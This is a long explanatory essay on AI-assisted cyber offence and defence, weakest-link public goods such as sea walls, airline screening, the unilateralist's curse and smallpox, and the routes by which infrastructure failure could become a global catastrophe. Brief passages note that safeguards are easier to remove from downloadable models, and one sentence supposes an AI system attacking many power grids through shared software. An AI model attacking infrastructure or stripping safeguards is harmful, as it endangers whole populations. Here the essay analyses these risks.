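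| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All repaired in time | 90% repaired in time | Half repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 68% | 99.9% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect better AI to help the attacker at first and the defender later. This happens when defenders repair every weak point in time, but if they repair only half, better AI on both sides never brings the danger back down. Equal access to AI therefore favours the defender only if the search for weak points is nearly complete and repairs are fast.

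The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. Defenders also usually have their program's source code, which attackers may lack unless the software is open source. XBOW, which tests security by attacking its clients' systems, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than an earlier Claude model, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

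In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. How long such a head start lasts depends on competitors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later, with safeguards against misuse and a separate programme for trusted users.

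Safeguards are easier to remove from models that anyone can download. The Decoder reports that on a set of 70 hacking tasks, the best downloadable models matched the leading closed models of four to five months earlier. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview, and the gap was wider in AISI's simulated networks. Still, anyone relying on a head start should probably plan for months rather than years.

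A few months is long enough to fix a phone or web browser that updates itself overnight, but it may be too short for a water company or power station. Their machines are difficult to stop while a fix is installed, and Thapa and colleagues also point to old equipment and few opportunities to test changes. Some suppliers have closed or no longer support the product, so nobody will write a fix.

Past attacks give an idea of how long repairs can take even in ordinary computers. In May 2017, the destructive program WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for 59 days earlier. NotPetya, another destructive program, used the same flaw 105 days after the fix came out. In January 2017, the search engine Shodan still found almost 200,000 internet services with Heartbleed, a flaw whose fix was nearly three years old.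 These figures don't measure industrial equipment directly, but the obstacles to repairing it suggest that fixes there would take even longer.

After the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems they cannot repair or monitor. A pumping station can disconnect its controls only if its staff can still run the pumps on site. Doing so removes an attacker's easiest remote route, even if the defender hasn't found every flaw.

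## Safety that depends on the least careful participant

The operator of a pumping station can disconnect its controls from the internet without anyone else's help, but many precautions work only if other people take them too. Maersk, for example, lost its network in 2017 because hackers had broken into the update system of a small Ukrainian software company.

### Totals, minimums and maximums

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer published a classification of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that such a good depends on the total contributed. Hirshleifer's counterexample was Anarchia, a circular island prone to flooding, where each resident decides how high to build the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest section and floods everyone. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985),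 a correction to the original article, gives this rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the protection that everyone gets and xᵢ is person i's contribution.

*Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four residents. Suppose they contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of effort.

| What counts | Resulting protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 12 | Neighbours piling sandbags on one shared wall |
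| The smallest contribution | 1 | A sea wall with a section for each resident |
| The largest contribution | 6 | Missile batteries firing at one incoming warhead, where a single hit is enough |

Few real cases fit one row exactly. Disease eradication resembles the sea wall, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. But a country that stops the disease at home saves lives there immediately, even if its neighbours do nothing. Economists call this a "weaker-link" good, meaning that contributions above the lowest still help, but less and less. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) uses the same idea to model how regions keep out foreign pests.

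Laboratory safety depends partly on the least careful laboratory, since a leak from any one could start an epidemic. The risk also depends on how many laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, and each one that improves makes everyone a little safer. When a generator fails, a power grid depends on its total reserves, because reserves across the connected system can make up the shortfall. But in 2003, one Ohio power company's overgrown trees and failed alarms helped black out much of the Northeast.

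AI development includes all three kinds. If one group discovers a reliable way to make AI systems safe and publishes it, everyone can use it, so the outcome depends on the largest contribution. Repairs to software flaws add up across thousands of defenders. Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation depends on the smallest contribution, because one developer can release it even if all the others object. But unlike the sea wall example, developers differ in what they can build, so a careless company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a fairly careful company with the strongest one.

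### Why large groups settle for little

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about sea walls on Anarchia because free riding, or enjoying a good that others provide, brings little advantage there. A resident who builds a low section gets flooded too. He thought this helped explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in experiments where participants chose in turn. The results strongly supported the theory, which predicts the least free riding when the smallest contribution determines the outcome and the most when the largest does.

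Choosing in turn removes much of the doubt about what others will do. The participants in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had to choose at the same time. In groups of 14 to 16, each person privately picked a whole number from 1 to 7, which represented effort, and then learned the smallest number that anyone in the group had picked. They did this ten times. Each person's pay for a round was:

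Pay = $0.60 + $0.20 × smallest number in the group − $0.10 × own number

If everyone picks 7, each person earns $1.30, and nobody can earn more by picking another number. But a person who picks 7 earns $0.10 if anyone else picks 1, while a person who picks 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others pick.

In the first round, 31% of participants picked 7 and only 2% picked 1. But the smallest number in a group was never above 4, so those who had picked 7 lost money, and most people soon lowered their choices. From the fourth round onwards, the smallest number was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72% of participants were picking 1. Pairs did much better when they stayed together from round to round, and 12 of those 14 pairs settled on 7. Pairs whose partners changed every round did not settle so reliably.

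Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such results to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what other people will choose. A simplified calculation shows why this doubt matters more in large groups. If the only choices are 1 and 7, picking 7 earns an extra 60 cents when everyone else picks 7 and loses 60 cents otherwise, so it is a good bet only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is above 50%. Suppose each of them is 95% likely to do so. The chance that all the others pick 7 is then 95% in a pair but only 49% in a group of 15, because the 14 probabilities multiply, as they do in a long series system, making it unreliable. A large group can therefore end up with the lowest standard even when each member is confident in every other member.

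Later experiments found several ways to raise effort. Roberto Weber (2006) slowly grew groups from two people to twelve. Some of these groups kept their effort above the minimum, provided that newcomers had seen how earlier members behaved, whereas groups that started with twelve people collapsed as before. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) let people announce their intended choices first, and effort rose even though the announcements weren't binding. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) raised the reward for coordination in groups that had already failed. Small increases worked as well as large ones, and effort mostly stayed high after the reward fell again. In all these experiments the stakes were a few dollars and every participant was able to pick 7, whereas countries fighting a disease face higher stakes and not all of them can make the full effort.

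### A careless neighbour

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) recount in *Interdependent Security* that the bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag reached the Pan Am flight in London by way of Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline that screened all its own passengers' bags could still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

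Kunreuther and Heal model two airlines, each deciding whether to screen the bags it checks in. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of losing a plane to one of its own bags, and a probability q of passing a bomb to the other airline. A disaster costs L, and a second bomb on the same plane adds no further damage. To keep the arithmetic simple, they set p at 0.2, q at 0.1, L at $1,000 and the cost of screening at $185. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

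| | Neighbour screens | Neighbour doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | $185 | $285 |
| Airline doesn't screen | $200 | $280 |

If the neighbour screens, the airline's own screening prevents an expected loss of pL, or $200, so it is worth the $185 cost. If the neighbour doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that one of its bags will destroy the plane anyway, in which case the airline's own screening saves nothing. Screening then prevents an expected loss of only p(1 − q)L, or $180, which is less than it costs. Both airlines would prefer that both screen, but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

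The number of participants matters much more for some dangers than for others. A bomb explodes only once, so an airline with nine careless neighbours faces about the same risk as an airline with one, if each neighbour spreads its transferred bags evenly. In the model, screening is still worth $181 to the airline with nine. A computer virus, however, can infect every machine on a network. With the same values of p and q, protecting one computer is worth $180 if there is one unprotected neighbour, $77 if there are nine and about $1 if there are 49. When many computers on a large network are unprotected, it can therefore be sensible for the remaining owners to leave theirs unprotected too.

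The model assumes that the airlines know these probabilities and that screening works perfectly on an airline's own bags. It also treats the threat as fixed, although a bomber who learns which airline doesn't screen will probably choose that one.

### One mistaken judgement among many

Carelessness and self-interest are not the only reasons why one participant may endanger the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but may misjudge what that is. Suppose that 100 laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is:

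1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who acts alone tends to be whoever has most overestimated the benefits. For example, in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but one person was enough, and the rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

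The 63% figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all of them relied on the same adviser, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be only 1%. Real groups are somewhere in between, because scientists read the same journals but also disagree.

The calculation also assumes that every laboratory is equally careful. If one laboratory has a 50% chance of publishing and the other 99 have a 0.5% chance each, the average is still about 1%, but the chance that at least one publishes rises to 70%. Eliminating the risk from the other 99 would reduce this only to 50%. Bringing the reckless laboratory up to the standard of the rest would reduce it to 39%, which is still high because the risk depends on the number of laboratories as well as on the least careful one.

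A rule that lets anyone stop an action creates the opposite danger. If a beneficial treaty needs 100 countries to ratify it and each has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 63% chance that it fails. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Requiring unanimous consent for every risky technology would therefore prevent some disasters but also block many good things.

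A majority vote avoids both extremes. In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the action's harm is about as large as a typical error, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action beneficial. Among five people who can act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, but the chance that a majority votes for it is only 3%. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest voting this way where people can communicate, and deferring to existing laws and customs where these already discourage acting alone. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could help someone make biological weapons, but a journal outside the agreement could still publish such papers.

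Bostrom and colleagues concede in the same paper that history may not support their advice. Galileo defied the Catholic Church, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in Galileo's time may have been too obedient for other reasons. Neither reply settles whether acting alone has done more good than harm, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses the concession to defend people who act alone. The case for deferring to others is strongest when nobody can undo the action, as with the rabbits. Other astronomers could check Galileo's claims and reject them if he was wrong.

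### How the world eradicated smallpox

The eradication of smallpox shows that a group can raise the contribution of its weakest members. The World Health Organization first adopted the goal in 1959, but with little international money. Miller, Barrett and Henderson report in *Control and Eradication* that some 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, while the disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. Many of the remaining countries were too poor to eliminate the disease alone, so appeals to try harder would have achieved little.

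In 1967 the WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox, with $2.4 million a year from its member states' compulsory contributions. This covered only about a tenth of the cost, which the Center for Global Development puts at $23 million a year. Over the whole campaign, international donors gave $98 million and the countries that still had smallpox spent $200 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States now saves as much as it contributed in total every 26 days, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

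Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the benefits of smallpox eradication to the world were more than 400 times the costs, yet finds that the campaign "very nearly failed" because it was so hard to finance. A student essay, Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, summarises one of his explanations, that each rich country could hope another would pay. Eradication depends on the weakest country, but the fund that helps the weakest country depends on total donations, so countries can free ride on what others give.

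The last country to eliminate a disease may also have too little reason to do so. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes Barrett's point that this country's success would benefit the whole world, but that it will consider only its own share of the benefit. As other countries get rid of the disease, fewer infected travellers arrive, so the last country faces less danger just when its help matters most. On Anarchia, by contrast, a higher wall elsewhere makes the lowest section more worth raising. Barrett (2003) concludes in *Global Disease Eradication* that coordination between countries will not always be enough, and that eradication generally needs strong international institutions.

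### Raising the lowest standard

Subsidies suit participants who are willing but poor. They can also be very cheap when the main problem is doubt about what others will do. In the airline example, a payment of just over $5 would be enough for one airline to screen its bags even if the other didn't. Screening would then be worth $200 to the other airline, more than its cost of $185, so that airline would screen without a subsidy. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when a change by some participants can lead the rest to follow, even if participants' costs and risks differ.

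If screening costs $220, a small push is not enough. Both airlines would be better off if both screened, because each would pay $220 instead of facing an expected loss of $280. But once one airline screens, the other can save $20 by not screening, so the pressure has to be permanent. A fine of more than $40 would make screening the cheaper choice whatever the other airline did, and if it worked, nobody would pay it. Subsidies cost the public money every year and may reward airlines that put off screening until they were paid.

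A minimum standard works best when most participants would take a precaution if they knew the others would too. It can give them that assurance, but only if inspectors can check that people follow it. It does much less for participants who lack the means to comply. A treaty ordering poor countries to eliminate smallpox, for example, would not have supplied the vaccine. An international standard also binds only the countries that accept it, and negotiators may weaken it to win over the most reluctant.

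Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it. An airline that had to cover damage to its neighbour would spend $220 on screening to avoid $300 in expected losses. But victims must prove where the harm came from, and Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most a hundredth of it. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit, but probably not enough to cover the damage from a pandemic.

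Excluding a careless participant is easy if the participants need one another. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen. The refusal would protect them, and the careless airline would lose customers. In experiments with the minimum-effort game, Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel (2016) let people choose whom to play with. Groups of all sizes reached the highest effort, mainly because members shut out anyone who chose low effort. But exclusion protects the others only if it also stops the harm from reaching them. A country outside a vaccination programme can still export the virus, and an AI developer outside an industry agreement can still release a model. Other companies can restrain such a developer only if they control something it needs, such as chips or data centres.

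It may also be possible to reduce the number of participants whose care matters. After the last natural case of smallpox, the remaining danger came from laboratories, as an escape that killed a woman in Britain in 1978 showed. Under WHO supervision, laboratories destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and only two, in the United States and Russia, may now keep the virus. If each laboratory had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, going from 50 laboratories to two would cut the chance of at least one leak from 39% to 2%. Reducing the number of holders would be much harder with an AI model after its release, because anyone who has downloaded it can make more copies at almost no cost.

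## From infrastructure failure to global catastrophe

A careless laboratory or software supplier can start a disaster, but much more has to go wrong before the disaster is global. Nearly all the infrastructure failures described so far stayed within one region or ended within weeks. An outage would become a global catastrophe only if it also met four conditions:

1. It reaches most of the world, so few unaffected countries can help.
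2. It outlasts the stocks of food, fuel and medicine that people live on in the meantime.
3. It removes the means of repair, such as spare equipment, skilled crews and the communications they use.
4. People cannot find other ways to get water, food and medical care.

An existential catastrophe would also have to be permanent.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for a global catastrophe, but a common one is the death of at least 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed about 3%. Real failures have met some of the four conditions, but not all four at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached computers around the world, but technicians had repaired nearly all of them within ten days. Hurricane Maria left some people in Puerto Rico without power for about eleven months in 2017 and 2018, but the mainland United States could send food,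 fuel and repair crews.

The four conditions are correlated, because a failure that reaches most of the world also leaves almost nobody able to send spare parts or food. Suppose, for illustration, that a large outage has a 10% chance of meeting each condition. If the conditions were independent, one large outage in 10,000 would meet all four. If worldwide reach raised the chance of each of the other three to 50%, one in 80 would.

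*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, similarly divides the route to extinction into three stages, in which a disaster starts to cause damage, reaches a global scale and then reaches everyone. Prevention, response and resilience can each stop it at one of these stages, but a single event may weaken several of these defences. For example, an outage that disables telephones slows the emergency response and makes it harder for survivors to organise food supplies.

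### Accounts of how an outage could grow

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a global catastrophe as a combination of a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. After an asteroid strike, for example, dust would spread through the atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests might fail for longer than people could cope with. A crop failure in one region would be far too small to count as a global catastrophe.

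It helps to separate an infrastructure failure from its spread, because a blackout has no obvious way to cross an ocean, while malicious software, infections and financial panics do. Pescaroli, Wicks and colleagues (2018) describe a less obvious route in *Increasing Resilience to Cascading Events*, arguing that an extreme solar storm and a well-aimed cyberattack could do damage through the same weak points, including satellite navigation and the remote controls of industrial equipment. Many telephone networks and banks also set their clocks by navigation satellites, which makes these satellites one of the few pieces of infrastructure that most of the world shares. The paper presents its two scenarios for testing emergency plans and does not estimate how likely they are.

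Avin and colleagues sort eight dangers by the systems they would damage and how they would spread. Asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way of producing food with little sun would help against all three. The classification can also include human failings. Before the Fukushima accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. But we cannot learn from a classification how likely any of these combinations is.

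The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is a stronger claim. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that white and grey balls may be enough to cause collapse. A traditional farm needed a family, draft animals and a blacksmith, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern one may also need satellites, computer chips and distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock or how much to order. Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock big enough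 to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

On this account, collapse has three preconditions. First, people can no longer return to simpler systems, because the old equipment has been scrapped and the workers who understood it have retired. Second, failures are rare enough for society to keep building long after it has lost the ability to go back. Third, failures either spread or share a cause. In a small example of a shared cause, carmakers discovered after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. The second precondition implies that preventing small failures could make the eventual one worse, as it may in power grids.

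The two hypotheses call for different remedies. Bostrom considers much stronger policing, to stop the few people who would use a black ball. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient, because policing would do little in the world he describes, where a catastrophe can happen without anyone intending harm.

Manheim says he would be wrong if critical systems started to favour robustness over efficiency, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or if engineers learned to find most weaknesses in advance. AI that finds software flaws could help engineers do this. His examples show that people depend on more things than they used to, but not that collapse has become more likely.

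The claim also depends heavily on the word "indefinitely". If the chance of collapse were a constant 10% a century, it would pass 50% after seven centuries and eventually approach certainty, even if fragility never grew. If it instead started at 10% and halved each century, the total chance would never exceed about 19%, however long civilisation lasted. The outcome therefore depends on whether people remove weaknesses faster than they add them, and nobody has measured this for civilisation as a whole.

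A related argument is that society produces most of the hazards it faces. Unlike asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and powerful AI exist because governments and companies expect to gain from building them. Competition also encourages them to cut spare capacity, so hazards and weaknesses can grow together. This argument explains why nobody may be responsible for the total danger, but it does not estimate how large that danger is.

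Some of these dangers cause harm only if something else goes wrong first. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, calls this latent risk. For example, if people were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a long infrastructure failure could stop the spraying. The planet would then warm rapidly when societies were least able to cope.

Latent risk could also help make a collapse permanent. Survivors might struggle to industrialise again because earlier generations had burned most of the easily accessible coal and oil. However, they would inherit refined metal and written knowledge that the first industrial societies lacked.

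Sienicki and Sienicki, who ask for separate evidence at every transition, express the role of permanence in a formula. In words, it is:

Existential risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss + chance of a permanent loss without one

If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and 1% of such catastrophes were permanent, the chance of a permanent catastrophe would be 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, because the paper gives no estimates. It warns against treating a slow recovery as a permanent loss. A society that is still poor fifty years after a collapse might recover in the next fifty, so anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery by any route.

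The paper also describes how a catastrophe could prevent repairs without destroying any equipment. A country may still have its engineers and spare parts but be unable to send them where they are needed, because telephones are down or nobody has clear authority. The delay then prolongs the telephone failure.

| Account | What it offers | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | A classification | Planners finding that it doesn't help them |
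| Pescaroli and colleagues | Scenarios for exercises | Tests in which the supposed weak points hold |
| Bostrom | An argument about single inventions | Good reasons to think that no black ball exists |
| Manheim | An argument with stated assumptions | Critical systems becoming more robust or easier to replace |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | A framework for checking arguments | A route to catastrophe that it cannot describe |

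None of these accounts makes a dated prediction of global collapse, but they rest on smaller, testable claims, for example about whether a power grid can restart by itself or how long a city's water supply would last without electricity.

### What recovery depends on

Engineers call it a black start when a grid restarts without outside help, as Portugal's had to in 2025. Because most power stations need electricity to start, it happens in stages:

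1. A station that can start from batteries or a diesel engine, often a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine, begins generating.
2. Operators connect it to a larger station and use its power to start that one.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, to keep demand equal to supply. A block may briefly need more than twice its usual power, because all its refrigerators and heaters switch on together.
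4. They match the timing of separate restarted areas and join them.

From the end of 2026, Great Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Restoration plans generally assume that most equipment still works. Delay makes restoration harder because the batteries that operate a substation's switches often last only about eight hours.

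Plans for restarting a power grid can fail. When a storm blacked out South Australia in September 2016, neither of the two generators that the market operator had hired to restart the grid worked as planned. Operators used power from neighbouring Victoria to reconnect most customers by about midnight. Venezuela had less outside help in March 2019. Its grid collapsed again during several restart attempts, so much of the country had little or no power for about a week.

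Texas came close to needing a black start in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and the grid's operators cut power to millions of customers. The head of the grid company later said the grid had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from total collapse. A federal inquiry found that most of the generators contracted to restart the grid had suffered outages or other faults during the storm. The cold was thus a common cause that threatened both the grid and its means of recovery.

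Damaged transformers would cause a much longer delay. A large power transformer changes the voltage of electricity as it enters or leaves a long-distance line. It can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer, and 144 weeks for one that connects a power station to the grid. The International Energy Agency reported that year that some buyers were waiting up to four years.

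Much of the time it takes to replace a transformer is spent waiting behind other orders. In the early 2010s, before the present shortage, the US Department of Energy reported waits of 5 to 16 months. A country that lost a few dozen transformers in an emergency could probably shorten the wait by taking over other customers' orders. If many countries lost transformers at once, they could not all do this. If, for example, the world needed 5,000 replacements and factories could make 1,000 a year, the last would arrive after five years, and only if the factories themselves had power and materials.

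Losing transformers does not always cause a blackout. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 of them at the Metcalf substation in California, but the electricity company rerouted power and repaired the site in 27 days. In 2014, however, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an unpublished federal analysis had found that losing just nine key substations on a hot day could black out the United States from coast to coast. It also reported an official memo suggesting that the blackout could last 18 months if attackers also destroyed a transformer factory. Outsiders cannot check how fully the analysis accounted for operators' ability to restore parts of the grid with the surviving equipment.

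Repair crews also need some of the services they are trying to restore. They use phones to coordinate and fuel to travel, and most filling stations need electricity to pump fuel. Hurricane Maria initially disabled about 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites. In Texas, the emergency power cuts stopped some equipment supplying natural gas to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse.

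A simple model shows how such dependence slows recovery. Let S be the share of services that still work, and suppose that crews restore this share each day:

Daily repair = a × S × (1 − S)

S appears because crews work faster when more services are available to them, and (1 − S) is the share still to be repaired. If a is 0.1, returning to 90% of normal takes 22 days from 50%, 44 days from 10% and 68 days from 1%. Recovery from 1% therefore takes about three times as long as recovery from 50%, but the collapse is not permanent.

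Recovery fails in this model if nothing survives and no outside help arrives, or if working equipment breaks down faster than crews can repair it. The second is more plausible for a complex society. Electricity companies might run out of specialised parts, for example, or lose so many workers that *a* falls as well. The model is far too simple to predict a real recovery time, but it helps show what anyone claiming permanent collapse would have to establish.

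### The record of past disasters

Blackouts have affected huge numbers of people briefly or small numbers for a long time. The table gives rough totals for two of the largest and for a hypothetical blackout of the whole United States.

| Blackout | People affected | Average time without power | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 31 July 2012 | 620 million | About half a day | 0.3 billion |
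| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | About three months | 0.3 billion |
| United States, hypothetical | 340 million | One year | 124 billion |

The hypothetical blackout is about 400 times as large as either real blackout. Most of the cascades that Luiijf and colleagues found in European news reports also stopped after one step, so no known failure comes close to a worldwide infrastructure collapse.

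Societies have also kept working under deliberate attack. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, despite heavy Allied bombing. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, Hiroshima's surviving districts had electricity again the day after the atomic bomb fell, and trains ran through the city the day after that. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most bombed Japanese cities had returned to their earlier rank in size within about 15 years.

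The German example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Allies did not make the power grid a main target. The same survey concluded that destroying power stations and substations would have seriously damaged war production. Ukraine is a better test because Russia has attacked its grid repeatedly since October 2022. On 23 November 2022, an attack disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear plants from the grid and blacked out most of the country, but operators restored much of the supply over the next few days. By 2024, the IEA estimated that Ukraine had lost about two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity. Ukraine's government, army and railways continued to operate despite long household power cuts and great hardship.

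Iraq fared worse in 1991, when Gulf War bombing cut its electricity production to a few per cent of the pre-war level and stopped many water and sewage works. A study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992 estimated that nearly 47,000 more young children than usual died in the first eight months of 1991. Later surveys cast doubt on such a large rise. Even 47,000 deaths would be about 0.3% of the population, and the estimate includes the effects of war, civil conflict and sanctions as well as the loss of power.

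COVID-19 strained many countries at once. In Resilience's *We Need to Talk About Catastrophic Global Risk* (1 March 2020), the physicist David Korowicz described how the pandemic could lead to a general collapse. He compared society to an operation that needs five specialist surgeons and has to stop if one is missing. Shortages of workers and parts could close companies, their losses could bring down banks, and without credit more companies would close. He argued that beyond some point no central bank could stop the process.

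Korowicz called this outcome very unlikely, and it didn't happen. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of the world's population. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 but passed its previous level the following year, a faster recovery than he expected. Power, water and food supplies continued almost everywhere. Governments and central banks spent and lent enormous sums, enough to stop the loop between companies and banks from escalating out of control.

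These cases are good evidence that people find substitutes and that damage to infrastructure rarely destroys a society. They are weaker evidence about failures that are larger or new in kind. Hiroshima could rely on the rest of Japan, and Ukraine received electricity, money and equipment from its allies. COVID-19 mainly killed people past working age, so most of the people who run power stations and water works could keep working. A virus that killed a tenth of working-age adults, or frightened most of them into staying at home, would make it much harder to keep these services running.

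The record is also short. If the world has gone 80 years without a global infrastructure collapse, and the annual chance has been constant, those years rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 3.7%. We have other reasons to think the true chance is much lower, including the separation of the world's power grids. But those reasons would not apply to a new cause that could reach many grids at once, such as an AI system that attacked all of them through shared software.

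Much older disasters are more informative about whether the damage would be permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, yet European societies recovered. However, most survivors knew how to grow food without machinery, and far fewer people in rich countries do today.

### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would create an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that could damage electronics and power lines over a very large area. The most frequently repeated estimate of what a long blackout would do is that a year without power after an EMP could kill up to 90% of Americans. The Task Force on National and Homeland Security, a private group, gives this estimate and attributes it to a commission that Congress set up to study EMP, in a passage quoted by the fact-checking site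 Lead Stories (2023).

At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the plot of *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel by William Forstchen. According to High Frontier (2016), a group that campaigns for missile defence, an explosion over Nebraska in the novel shuts down the country's infrastructure, and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked William Graham, chairman of the EMP commission, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the right range. He said the country had no experience of such a loss, but about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a mainly rural economy.

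Later speakers gave the figure more authority than this exchange could support. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that one estimate had two-thirds of Americans dying within about a year and another put the deaths as high as nine in ten. He referred the senators to the commission's 2008 report, which warns that many people may die but does not calculate a death rate. Inside Defense reported that Bartlett himself used 80% when he spoke about a large solar storm.

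Forstchen angrily denied a *Popular Mechanics* claim that the figure began with his novel, according to NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site. He told Fox News that congressional reports from 2002 and 2008 put the deaths at 80% to 90%. He and the commission may both have drawn on older guesses. The physicist Lowell Wood had told an earlier congressional hearing that an EMP would return the country to the technology of a century before, which could not support today's population. But nobody has published a model that produces the 90% figure, so the novel, the hearing and the later testimony are not independent evidence for it.

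Graham's comparison with a rural economy is a weak basis for the number. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, a tenth of its 2008 population, but 76 million, a quarter, in 1900, when very few homes had electricity. The comparison could be too pessimistic, because Americans today have trucks, antibiotics and much higher crop yields, or too optimistic, because most of them lack the horses, hand tools and farming skills that Americans had in 1900.

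There would be food at first, at least if the blackout began after a harvest. About 250 kilograms of maize has enough calories to feed an adult for a year, so 340 million people would need about 85 million tonnes. American farmers harvested nearly 390 million tonnes in 2023, over four times as much. People could not live well on maize alone, and most of it would be far from the cities. Survival would depend on whether the government could find enough fuel to move grain and run water pumps, and whether other countries could send more.

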